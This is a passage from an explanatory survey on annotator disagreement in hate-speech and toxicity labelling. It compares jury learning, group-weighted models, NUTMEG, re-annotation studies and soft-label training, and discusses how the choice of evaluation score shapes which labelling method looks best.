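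1. The developer decides who should fill the 12 seats of a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian jurors.
2. The system draws annotators who fit the seats and predicts how each of them would rate the comment.
3. It averages the 12 predictions, repeats the draw with other annotators who fit, and reports the median result.

The seats can depend on the comment, so that more women judge misogynistic comments and more Black jurors judge racist ones.

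A standard model trained on combined ratings predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. The error was 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used only the annotators' groups, and 0.61 for the full version, which also used which individual gave each rating. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the information about individuals.

The standard model had an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62. Training on vote shares left this kind of gap between men and women unchanged on EPIC, where the model had one output for everybody.

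Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share of seats they effectively had in the original dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. So the choice of jurors affects decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that the changed decisions were better.

A person composing a jury has to notice whom a comment targets. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues automated that step, using the same comments. One model predicts which group a text targets. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the text and a short description of that annotator. Together, they predict how members of the target group would rate the text.

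The error in predicting the average rating by target-group members was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that predicted a single rating per text. For individual members' ratings, it was 0.73, compared with 0.89. Identifying the target was also difficult. Of 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, the model listed exactly the right groups for 58 and got at least part of the list right for 81.

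Survey answers about annotators' online experiences, such as whether they considered toxic comments a problem, reduced the error as much as demographic details did. Across all annotators, adding either to the text cut the error from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding both cut it to 0.69.

### Choosing the weights after training

Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) developed a model that needs to know only each annotator's group, not who the annotator is. It has separate parts for annotator groups and target groups. During training, it handles each label in four steps:

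1. A language model turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. The system adds a list of numbers that represents the annotator's group and another that represents the target group.
3. One output belonging to the annotator's group and one belonging to the target group each read the result and score the labels "toxic" and "not toxic".
4. The system adds the two sets of scores and converts them into probabilities.

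Both outputs are computed from numbers that reflect both groups, so the model can learn that Black annotators respond differently to posts about Black people than to other posts. Four annotator groups and four target groups need only eight outputs, compared with 16 if every pairing had its own. With 20 groups of each kind, the totals would be 40 and 400. Fewer outputs help because some pairings are rare. The corpus has only 621 labels from Asian annotators on posts targeting Asian people.

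The weights come in when the trained model makes a prediction. For a post that targets group t, the probability that it is toxic is

sum over annotator groups a of π(a, t) × P(toxic | post, a, t)

where π(a, t) is the weight the developer gives to annotator group a on posts about group t. The weights for each target group add up to one.

This example uses a post that targets Asian people and invented predictions of how each annotator group would judge it. The third column of weights matches each group's share of the labels in the corpus.

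| Annotator group | Predicted chance of "toxic" | Equal weights | Weights by share of labels | All weight on the target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 70% | 25% | 7% | 100% |
| Black | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Latinx | 45% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| White | 30% | 25% | 76% | 0% |
| **Weighted result** | | 46% | 35% | 70% |

The post counts as toxic only if all the weight goes to Asian annotators. The trained model is the same in every column, so a developer can compare policies without retraining it.

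In their tests, Gupta and colleagues put all the weight on the target group. They compared their model with two baselines on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. TextAug, based on the method in *When the Majority is Wrong*, adds the annotator's group to the text. CondMTL has an output for each target group but does not use information about the annotators. The table shows each model's recall by group.

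| Model | Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, all labels | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| New model, one label per annotator group | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| TextAug | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| CondMTL | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The new model narrowed the gap while raising recall for every group. Recall rose least for the Black group, which already had the highest. The ratio of the lowest recall to the highest improved to 0.76, from 0.64 for TextAug and 0.52 for CondMTL. Macro F1 also rose, to 0.65 from 0.55 and 0.49, so the model wasn't simply flagging more posts.

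Those results assume that the system is given the group that each post targets. When another model detected the group instead, with 77% to 87% accuracy depending on the group, the gaps were 0.20 for the new model, 0.25 for TextAug and 0.30 for CondMTL.

### What the recall gap can't settle

Gupta and colleagues trained both baselines on individual annotations, including outvoted ones, so keeping those labels can't explain why the new model had a narrower gap. The difference must come from how the model uses the labels. The researchers suggest that modelling disagreement can reduce disparities that arise when label aggregation suppresses minority views, but they didn't train a baseline on aggregated labels, so they couldn't measure those disparities.

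The version with one label per annotator group casts further doubt on the outvoted labels' role. It merges the labels within each group, so a Black annotator outvoted by other Black annotators on a post has little or no effect on training. Yet this version's gap was also 0.17. Keeping every label raised macro F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65.

The results also don't show that weighting the target group helps. The researchers report only predictions that put all the weight on the target group, so the improvement might be just as large with equal weights. That comparison would be easy to run because it needs no new training. The baselines also differ from the new model in other ways. TextAug adjusted 67 million parameters during training, compared with about 626,000 for the new model, and it may have had too few labels to train that many well.

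Some of the groups in the test are small. If the researchers scored the models only on labels from target-group members, as their tally of the data suggests, the test set has roughly 124 labels from Asian annotators. A recall of 0.53 would then have a margin of error of at least nine percentage points. Comparisons between models are more reliable than this margin suggests, because the researchers tested every model on the same posts.

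A better test would train one architecture four ways: on majority labels, on all labels without identities, on labels linked to the annotators' real groups, and on labels linked to groups assigned at random. If the model trained with real groups did no better than the one trained with random groups, the improvement would not depend on who the annotators were.

### Groups say little about individuals

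In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used random groups to test whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They started from the design with one output per annotator and added a layer for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. They trained the model on labels from about 5,000 people. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups while keeping the group sizes the same.

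For women, macro F1 was 62.23 without the group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. None of the differences was statistically significant for any group. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, and 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including judging politeness and offensiveness. When the model had already trained on an annotator's other labels, giving it the person's age, gender, race and education helped a little, but giving it an ID number for that person helped much more. For annotators the model hadn't trained on, adding demographic details to the text made practically no difference. The benefit of these details for known annotators came mainly from people with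 a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an ID number.

Recognition of this kind may have inflated the results in *When the Majority is Wrong*. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the model could probably recognise many people from its training data. Adding only the annotator's race to the text left the error at 0.88, the same as with the text alone. But recognition can't explain all of the improvement, because adding only race, view of toxic posts and social media use lowered the error to 0.79, and an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of those answers.

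A group's average can be the right thing to consult even if it is a poor guide to individuals. Suppose 60% of a group's members find a post offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else, and members are 10% of the population. Guessing "not offensive" for everybody will be right 58% of the time, and guessing the majority answer of each person's group will be right 60% of the time. Knowing the group improves the guesses by only two percentage points, even though most members give the opposite answer from most other people.

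The random-group experiment also covered toxic comments in general. Its researchers expect annotators' demographic groups to matter more when the texts are about those groups, and Gupta and colleagues' model is designed for such texts. There is little evidence that weighting labels by demographic group would help with other texts.

Developers can also group annotators by how they vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that predict an answer for each cluster of annotators who tend to agree. These models classified texts better than a model trained on majority labels or models of individual annotators. Clustering needs no demographic data, but it can't identify whose view deserves more weight, because annotators who share a blind spot will also end up in the same cluster.

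### What annotators risk

Collecting data on identity can harm the people whose views it is meant to include. Fleisig and colleagues warn that detailed answers may make annotators identifiable, and that members of a persecuted group may not be safe disclosing their membership. Their model with three questions lets annotators reveal less. It doesn't ask about sexual orientation or religion, and its individual predictions were about as accurate as those of a model with full demographic information.

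Gupta and colleagues' model needs even less information, only group membership. A drawback of using broad categories is that the method, which is meant to protect small groups, excluded some of the smallest. The researchers left out posts about Middle Eastern people, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because some pairings of annotator and target group had too few labels.

Relying on members of targeted groups also means asking them to read attacks on themselves. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that labelling such material harms annotators' mental health, and that the harm may be greater for the people it targets. A developer who sends every racist post to Black annotators would improve the data but expose those annotators to more of this harm.

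### Who sets the weights

Whoever decides how much each group's view counts can abuse that power. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their weights to favour an already privileged group. Gordon and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that ordinary training also sets weights, but without anybody choosing them. They calculate that the "jury" implied by their dataset was 74% white, because of who had labelled the comments. If a developer states the weights openly, other people can at least dispute them.

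Fleisig and colleagues worry that people composing a jury may misjudge whom a text targets or favour jurors who share their opinions, so their system selects the target group automatically. But a person still decided that the system should predict the target group's view. That rule gives no clear answer when a post accuses one social minority of harming another. The system can predict both groups' reactions, but a person has to decide what to do if they conflict.

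### Disagreement inside the target group

Putting all the weight on Black annotators doesn't settle how to label a post that 55% of them call racist and 45% don't. Gupta and colleagues' system chooses the more probable label, so some members of the target group can still outvote others. For example, Black women may see something in a post about Black women that most Black annotators miss. Finer categories would help, but the system would have fewer labels to learn from in each.

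Fleisig and colleagues treat the spread of opinion within the group as useful information. Their model predicted the variance of members' ratings with an average error of 1.22, compared with 1.69 for the baseline. They suggest that posts on which members disagree may need extra attention. A developer could send these to human moderators instead of letting the model decide.

Some disagreement among members will also come from carelessness, which group weights amplify along with everything else. NUTMEG, a statistical method that uses annotators' backgrounds, tries to remove such errors without removing differences between groups. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations, who are more likely to have the relevant standpoint than annotators picked by race or gender alone. They also recommend asking annotators for the reasons behind their labels.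 If the outvoted lawyer in the elder-law example had noted that the client's son now owns her house, the other four could have rechecked the description.

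## How to tell a mistake from a real difference of judgement

Asking annotators for their reasons is one way to find out whether an outvoted label is a mistake, since vote counts alone aren't enough to tell. People who see outvoted labels as information and people who see them as mistakes disagree about how many are errors that the annotator would withdraw on careful reading, and about whether anyone can identify those errors.

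### Why a 2–1 vote can't answer the question

Suppose three people label each post in a collection A or B. Every post has one right answer, and each annotator slips on 20% of posts. The share of posts with a 2–1 vote will be

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.48

Now suppose annotators make no mistakes, but every post divides them. Four fifths sincerely read it one way and one fifth the other, and the minority is made up of different people each time. The vote will again be 2–1 on 48% of posts, so the votes look the same as in the earlier collection, where all the disagreement was error. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a 2–1 vote in HateXplain may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

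A developer could tell the two collections apart by asking the outvoted annotators to label the same posts again. Annotators with a sincere view would always repeat their label. In the collection with slips, annotators would repeat their outvoted label only 32% of the time. That label has an 80% chance of being wrong, in which case the annotator would repeat it 20% of the time, and a 20% chance of being right, in which case the annotator would repeat it 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

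Disagreements between annotators in real datasets have a mix of causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* distinguishes four, with examples from a task in which people label remarks as offensive or not.

| Cause | Example | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary lapse | An annotator who doesn't mind "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" marks it offensive once | Label changes |
| Hard item | Neither annotator can settle on an answer for "Oh, that's just perfect" | Label changes |
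| Stable tendency | An annotator who considers sarcasm offensive keeps missing it in "Whatever you say, boss" | Label stays the same |
| Lasting difference of interpretation | One annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another doesn't | Label stays the same |

Asking annotators to label the same items again can expose lapses, but it can't distinguish a mistake that someone makes every time from a real difference of judgement. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know who the annotators are or why they chose their labels.

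### Asking the same person twice

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends having annotators label the same items again, particularly when the task is subjective. People may disagree about the best ice cream flavour, for example, but each person should give the same answer when asked again. The researchers knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had made this check.

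The check also gives a rough limit on how much disagreement slips can explain. If an annotator slips with probability e on a two-label task, the same person's two labels for an item differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and three people split 2–1 with probability 3e(1 − e). Slips alone would therefore produce 2–1 votes 1.5 times as often as people contradict themselves. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators changed their labels on about 7% of repeated comments, so slips would explain 2–1 votes on only about 10% of comments, and any further disputes need another explanation. The limit is too low if annotators remember their first answers, because this makes them look more consistent than they are.

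In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When they saw 24 pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, they gave exactly the same rating to between 16 and 19, depending on the kind of similarity they were judging, and were never more than one point off. That is good consistency for a five-point scale, but a one-point change can flip the label if a developer later reduces the scale to two categories.

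*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes much less stable judgements. Annotators scored how subjective each text was, and for 250 of the texts their scores were only weakly correlated. When two of the annotators later scored those texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Much of the original disagreement was evidently not a lasting difference of judgement. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the texts partly by how far apart the first scores were, which would make agreement in the first round look lower than it was.

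### Asking more people

One dissenting vote among five is weak evidence of either a mistake or a real difference of judgement. If all five annotators read every post the same way but each slips 5% of the time, exactly one of them will slip on about 20% of posts. With more annotators, slips are easier to tell apart from real minority views. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses the DICES-990 dataset, which has 123 annotations for every comment. At a 5% slip rate, about six of the 123 annotators would choose the wrong label. If 25 chose it, slips would be a very unlikely explanation.

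The 25 annotators could still have misread the item in the same way, for example because they didn't know a slang term. Few developers can afford 123 labels per item, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a few.

### NUTMEG: a true label for each group

One way is to compare annotators with others from the same background. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE, the earlier system that treats disagreement as a sign of carelessness. Their statistical model assumes that labels arise as follows:

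1. Each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. Two groups may have the same true label or different ones.
2. Each time annotators label an item, they either try or label carelessly. An annotator's competence is the probability of trying.
3. Annotators who try always give their group's true label.
4. Annotators who are careless choose by personal habit, without regard to the item.

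The software sees only the labels and each annotator's group. It searches for the true labels, competences and habits that best explain them.

Suppose four annotators label a post "not offensive" and a fifth, the only member of a small group, labels it "offensive". Suppose also that every annotator tries 80% of the time and flips a coin otherwise, so that each vote matches the true label 90% of the time. MACE estimates one true label for everybody. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of nine, so the dissenter's label has a 1 in 730 chance of being right. NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for the small group. The other four votes don't affect that estimate, so the dissenter's label has a 90% chance of being the group's true label.

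This protects the group's view, but it also means that when only one member labels an item, that member's mistake is likely to become the group's label. NUTMEG can identify careless members only by comparing them with other members. If a group makes up 20% of the annotators and each item has five labels, only about 26% of items will have labels from two or more members, and 33% will have none. NUTMEG can estimate the group's missing label from other items to which the remaining groups gave the same labels.

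Ivey and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every true label. They created 150 annotators, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. Across the simulations, the groups had opposite true labels on anywhere from none to all of the items, and the rate of careless labelling ranged from zero to 25%.

As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting, MACE and three other methods became worse at finding the smaller group's true labels. NUTMEG remained accurate for that group and lost little accuracy for the larger one. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who relied on MACE could therefore mistake good annotators for bad ones. NUTMEG's accuracy for the smaller group fell by an average of 4.2% as carelessness rose from zero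 to 25%.

NUTMEG's estimates of how often the groups disagreed were also inaccurate when the true rate was very low or very high. It overestimated the rate when the groups rarely disagreed, so some of the differences it reports between similar groups will be errors.

Small groups need many more labels. In a second simulation, with 10% careless labelling and groups that disagreed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy if the smaller group made up 30% of annotators. If it made up 10%, more than 15 were needed.

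NUTMEG's main weakness is its assumption that members of a group agree whenever they label carefully. Ivey and colleagues built this assumption into their simulated annotators, so their simulations show only how well NUTMEG works when the assumption is true. Real groups contain sincere disagreement, and the random-group experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that there is a lot of it. NUTMEG would treat a member with an unusual but considered view as careless. It would do the same to an elder-law specialist grouped with other lawyers, unless the dataset recorded specialisms.

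### What NUTMEG did for trained models

Ivey and colleagues then used real labels from POPQUORN, a collection of texts rated for politeness and offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. They reduced the ratings to two labels and ran NUTMEG separately with groups defined by gender, age, race and education. They trained language models on the results, with one output per group, and compared them with models trained on majority labels, models trained on MACE's labels, and models trained on all the labels with a separate output for every annotator. They tested how closely each model matched each group's label shares among annotators left out of training.

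On politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest, and even those trained on majority labels often did better than those trained on all the labels. On offensiveness, the differences between methods were not significant. The researchers read through the offensiveness data and found a lot of disagreement that probably had little to do with demographics, such as whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word was offensive.

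The politeness result is evidence that some outvoted labels only add error, because models did better without them even when the test counted everybody's labels. But the comparison changes the model's outputs as well as its training labels. The model trained on all the labels had to learn an output for each annotator, often from few examples, while NUTMEG's model needed only one for each group. Training a model with group outputs on all the labels would show how much of the gain came from removing careless labels. The researchers also left out groups that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the experiment didn't test the smallest groups.

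### The words annotators marked in HateXplain

The words that HateXplain's annotators marked to justify their labels are another kind of evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues compared these marks on posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and others "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". These posts made up 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6%), moderately more than the third or so expected if disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels.

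For 58% of the pairs of annotators who disagreed on these posts, at least half of the words that either annotator marked were marked by both. Some pairs had marked exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues think these annotators applied different thresholds, and to test this they suggest replacing the categories with a severity scale from 1 to 5. If annotators see the same severity and differ only over where hate speech begins, they should disagree less on the scale.

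The marks make it less likely that annotators chose words at random, but they are weaker evidence that annotators read carefully. Somebody who skims a post will still notice a slur and mark it along with everybody else, even if the writer was quoting it to object to it. The marks also don't show where a different threshold comes from. HateXplain has no demographic data, so the researchers can't tell whether a threshold reflects a community's shared standard or one person's habit.

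Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three versions of the same language model to see whether the outvoted labels helped.

| Training | Accuracy on all posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 57.9% |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 57.7% |
| Separate output per annotator | 68.8% | 54.5% |

Neither soft labels nor separate outputs raised accuracy on the disputed posts. The separate outputs did especially badly on disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive", where accuracy fell from 45% to 25%.

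These scores can't show that the outvoted labels contain no information, because the correct answer in the test was always the majority label. Averaging the separate outputs also recombines the annotators' views. The models did differ in confidence when they were wrong about posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", with the majority-trained model averaging 71% and the model with separate outputs 50%.

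### Asking annotators to defend their labels

A more direct approach is to ask annotators whether they stand by what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, did this for 500 pairs of sentences. Four trained annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it stood by their reason.

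In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said preprints could cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four annotators accepted their reasons. The third chose "follows", but all four later rejected the reason for it, including the annotator who had written it. The fourth chose "contradicts" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. Two of the others accepted that reason, but the fourth annotator withdrew it.

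Across the 500 pairs, the annotators had chosen 878 different labels, and 129 of these (14.7%) turned out to be errors. After the annotators removed them, the average fell from 1.76 labels per pair to 1.5, so much of the disagreement remained. The researchers had drawn the pairs from a collection that people were known to disagree about, so the figures don't describe ordinary data.

Vote counts were a useful but unreliable guide to these errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from fewest votes to most, 42 of the first 100 were errors, nearly three times the overall rate. At least one annotator still defended each of the other 58, so deleting every label with few votes would have removed more defended labels than errors on this task. Fellow annotators' judgements of the reasons did only slightly better, with 47 errors in the first 100, and GPT-4, now an old model, found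 46.

An annotator can defend a label that is wrong, and the verdict on a reason can depend on who judges it. Annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons, while a majority of their colleagues rejected 17%. If colleagues decide which labels to delete, the decision is still made by majority vote, but on reasons instead of labels. Letting annotators judge their own reasons avoids this, although those who see three colleagues' reasons may give in to them, and others may stubbornly defend a mistake. An audit in which an outside expert found 69% of disagreements about sexism valid avoids both problems, but it depends on one person's judgement.

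*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed these data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high on ambiguous sentence pairs as on clear ones. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous pairs. When an error meant a label that its own annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. People were therefore more likely to stand by their labels on the pairs where they disagreed most.

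Some annotators rejected their own labels much more often than others did, but the rate hardly varied between sentence pairs. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting differences of interpretation. With only four annotators, it may also mean that some people are more willing than others to admit a mistake. The researchers warn that such patterns are "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences, since people can agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

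### What happens when the errors are gone

If withdrawn labels are errors, removing them should improve a model. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested this by training two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the sentence pairs with and without the withdrawn labels, then scoring them on other pairs against the label shares of 100 crowdworkers. Both models did worse without the withdrawn labels. BERT's distance from the crowdworkers, measured by KL divergence, rose from 0.170 to 0.251, and its F1 score fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

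Softer targets offer a simpler explanation for this result than the idea that even mistakes carry information. Zuo and colleagues gave equal probability to every label that remained on an item. If an annotator withdrew one of two labels, the target changed from 50/50 to 100/0, so removing errors also made the model more certain. The crowdworkers' labels in the test must also contain mistakes, and nobody removed those.

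Zuo and colleagues also automated the search for errors. Four language models wrote reasons for each possible label and scored them, and a label with no convincing reason counted as an error. Removing these labels from the human data raised F1 in all 24 combinations of settings but reduced KL divergence in only one. The automated search was worse than counting votes at finding labels that people had withdrawn. At best, 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious had been withdrawn, compared with 42 for counting votes. The researchers warn that it may also inherit the language models' social biases and marginalise minority perspectives.

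A cheaper approach, which doesn't require annotators to give reasons, is to train a model on majority labels and treat a label as suspect if the model never becomes confident of it. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) tested such a model on three collections of social media posts. It was less confident on posts that divided the annotators, so the method would flag real disagreement along with errors. They then trained another model on each annotator's own labels. On posts where the first model had given the majority label a probability below 50%, the new model was more confident of the outvoted labels than of the majority ones.

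Anand and colleagues see this as a sign that the new model learned from the outvoted labels. It may have, but on a task with two labels, a model that gives the majority label a probability below 50% already gives the outvoted label a higher one, and another model given the same text is likely to do the same. The result is a good reason not to delete labels just because a model gives them a low probability, but it doesn't show that the outvoted annotators were right.

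### Which evidence counts for what

Before collecting any of this evidence, a developer can check whether the annotators' question has a single answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place tasks on a scale from counting how often the name Susan appears in a document to judging whether a remark is sexist. They add that even the most subjective task produces some plain errors.

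Like Aroyo and Welty, they warn against forcing agreement with detailed rules. In one project to sort television programmes by violence, annotators reached high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. They had followed the rules, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

The table lists what a developer can check about a particular outvoted label, and how each check can mislead.

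| Check | Suggests information | Suggests error | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator labels the item again after a delay | Same label | Different label | People repeat some mistakes every time |
| The annotator rereads the reason for the label | Stands by it | Withdraws it | People can be stubborn or give in to colleagues |
| Others from the annotator's group label the item | Most choose the outvoted label | Most choose the majority label | The annotator may be the group's only specialist |
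| Many more people label the item | More choose the outvoted label than slips would explain | No more choose it than slips would explain | Many people can share a misreading |
| The annotator labels items with clear answers | Nearly always right | Often wrong | Careful people still slip, and careless ones are sometimes right |
| The developer examines the question | It calls for personal judgement | It has an answer that anyone can verify | Many questions are a mixture of both |

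## What the accuracy loss and the fairness gain measure

A developer who can't tell which outvoted labels are mistakes can still train one model with all the outvoted labels and one without them, and compare the scores. The result depends on which answers the test counts as right. If it counts the majority label as right, training on outvoted labels can lower a model's score whether or not those labels are correct.

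### How extra weight changes a model's answers

Raising the label temperature never gives an outvoted label more weight than the majority label, so a model that could learn every text's target separately would match the majority labels at any temperature. Accuracy falls because models give similar predictions to similar texts, so they average those texts' targets.

Suppose ten posts are so alike that a model gives them all the same probabilities. On seven of them, the annotators split 4–1 for A ("not offensive"). On the other three, they all chose B ("offensive"). Cross-entropy training settles on the average of the ten targets, so with plain soft labels the model's probability of A is

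(7 × 0.80 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.56

The model answers A, which matches the majority label on seven posts out of ten. At T = 2, the average is

(7 × 0.67 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.47

The model now answers B on all ten posts, and its accuracy against the majority labels drops from 70% to 30%. The answer flips at a temperature of about 1.5.

The flip is possible because upweighting leaves the targets of the three unanimous posts at 100% B while moving the other seven towards equal shares. This also gives unanimous votes more influence over similar posts.

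Plain soft labels can flip an answer too. If six posts split 3–2 for A and four split 5–0 for B, a model trained on majority labels gives A a probability of 60%, and one trained on soft labels gives it 36%. Answering B instead of A lowers majority-aligned accuracy from 60% to 40%, but it raises the number of annotator votes the answer agrees with from 18 to 32 out of 50. The two measures differ because majority-aligned accuracy counts a 3–2 majority as much as a 5–0 one. In the earlier example, 28 of the 50 votes were for A, so the flip at T = 2 lowers both measures.

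### Why scores against vote shares peak at T = 1

In the temperature experiment on legal problems, the match with the lawyers' vote shares peaked at T = 1, but majority-aligned accuracy did not. This peak is to be expected from the definition of cross-entropy. On a post with a 4–1 vote, a model that outputs 80/20 has a cross-entropy of 0.50 against the vote shares. Outputting 67/33, the target at T = 2, raises it to 0.54, and outputting 94/6, the target at T = 0.5, raises it to 0.62. Cross-entropy equals the uncertainty in the votes plus the KL divergence between the votes and the model's output, which is zero only when the two match. A model that learns altered shares will therefore score worse on a test that uses the unaltered ones. This would be true even if every outvoted label were a mistake, provided that the annotators of the test items made mistakes equally often.

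Kurniawan and colleagues, however, scored their models with soft F1, which doesn't always behave like cross-entropy. Soft F1 measures overlap, the average share of the votes that the model's probabilities cover. The table gives the overlap and cross-entropy for the ten similar posts from the first example.

| Training target | Model's probability of A | Majority-aligned accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
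|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 70% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 56% | 70% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Soft label, T = 2 | 47% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Soft labels at T = 1 have the best cross-entropy, but majority labels have the best overlap. A model that can't tell texts apart gets a higher overlap by fitting the most common kind of text. So the arithmetic made the peak on the legal problems likely if the models could distinguish most of those problems, but didn't guarantee it.

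### Do soft scores favour soft labels?

A model that matches the vote shares may not make better decisions. *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, a 2021 paper on scoring models when annotators disagree, points out that a website must eventually remove a comment or leave it up. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that the soft scores proposed by Kurniawan and colleagues measure how closely a model matches people's judgements, not how good its decisions are.

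The accuracy and fairness measures can favour different models. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), training on hard labels gave a macro F1 of 0.616, and the best soft-label training gave 0.607. But the soft-label model was much better at matching the share of annotators who chose each label.

The comparison of 14 training methods by Kurniawan and colleagues shows how much the choice of score matters. It covered 78 settings, each a combination of dataset, language model and measure, although some methods didn't apply to every dataset. Soft labels and repeated labelling each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of them. Sorting their list of exceptions by type of measure gives these counts:

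| Type of measure | Soft labels clearly better | Repeated labelling clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (compares with the majority's answer) | 18 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
| Soft (compares with the vote shares) | 50 of 52 | 49 of 52 |

Outvoted labels usually helped under hard scoring too, although soft scoring favours these two methods. On the legal problems, both methods beat majority labels under hard scoring with RoBERTa, which the fairness study also used. With LLaMA 3, a larger model, neither method clearly beat them. The fairness study reports only soft scores, so we can't tell from it whether OLMo 2, the larger model it used, lost accuracy against the majority labels.

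Another result supports Kurniawan and colleagues' reply that soft scoring doesn't guarantee an advantage to methods that train on the votes. In 23 of 26 settings, repeated labelling and soft labels did at least as well on a soft score as models trained directly on that score, which should have had the greatest advantage.

They also had eighteen lawyers make about 1,200 comparisons of model predictions, covering 445 legal problems. A lawyer read a problem, chose the relevant areas of law, then saw two models' predictions and picked the one they judged more accurate. With RoBERTa, the lawyers' preferences correlated about as strongly with soft F1 (0.80) as with hard F1 (0.79). With LLaMA 3, the correlations were 0.34 for soft F1 and 0.00 for hard F1, and neither was statistically significant. The lawyers' choices therefore give only modest support for soft F1 over hard F1.

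The lawyers' preferences also give a ranking of the 13 training methods that doesn't depend on any score. Soft labels came first with LLaMA 3 and fifth with RoBERTa, while majority labels came fourth and eighth. Repeated labelling came eighth and sixth, so it beat majority labels only with RoBERTa, the smaller model. This is some of the best evidence that soft labels improve a model's answers as well as its scores, but it comes from a single dataset.

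Label quality also seems to matter. Uma and colleagues found that soft labels beat majority labels and expert "gold" labels on both hard and soft scores when good annotators had given many judgements per item. Otherwise, training on gold and soft labels together generally did best on hard scores. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the accuracy gained by collecting new labels from the accuracy gained by making them soft. It found that the greater benefit of soft labels was matching people's uncertainty.

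### When the majority's labels are the test

A lower score against majority labels is a real loss of accuracy only if those labels are right. In the elder-law example, the test label would be property law, so a model that learned from the outvoted specialist to answer "elder law" would be marked wrong.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed asking how many annotators would agree with a model's answer. To avoid counting slips as opinions, they estimate each annotator's "primary label", the one that the person would choose most often if they could label the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. The estimate has three steps for a task with two labels:

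1. Find the share r of repeated items on which annotators contradict themselves.
2. Calculate the chance f that any one label differs from the annotator's primary label, which is (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2.
3. Adjust each label's share of the vote to (share − f) ÷ (1 − 2f), with a minimum of zero.

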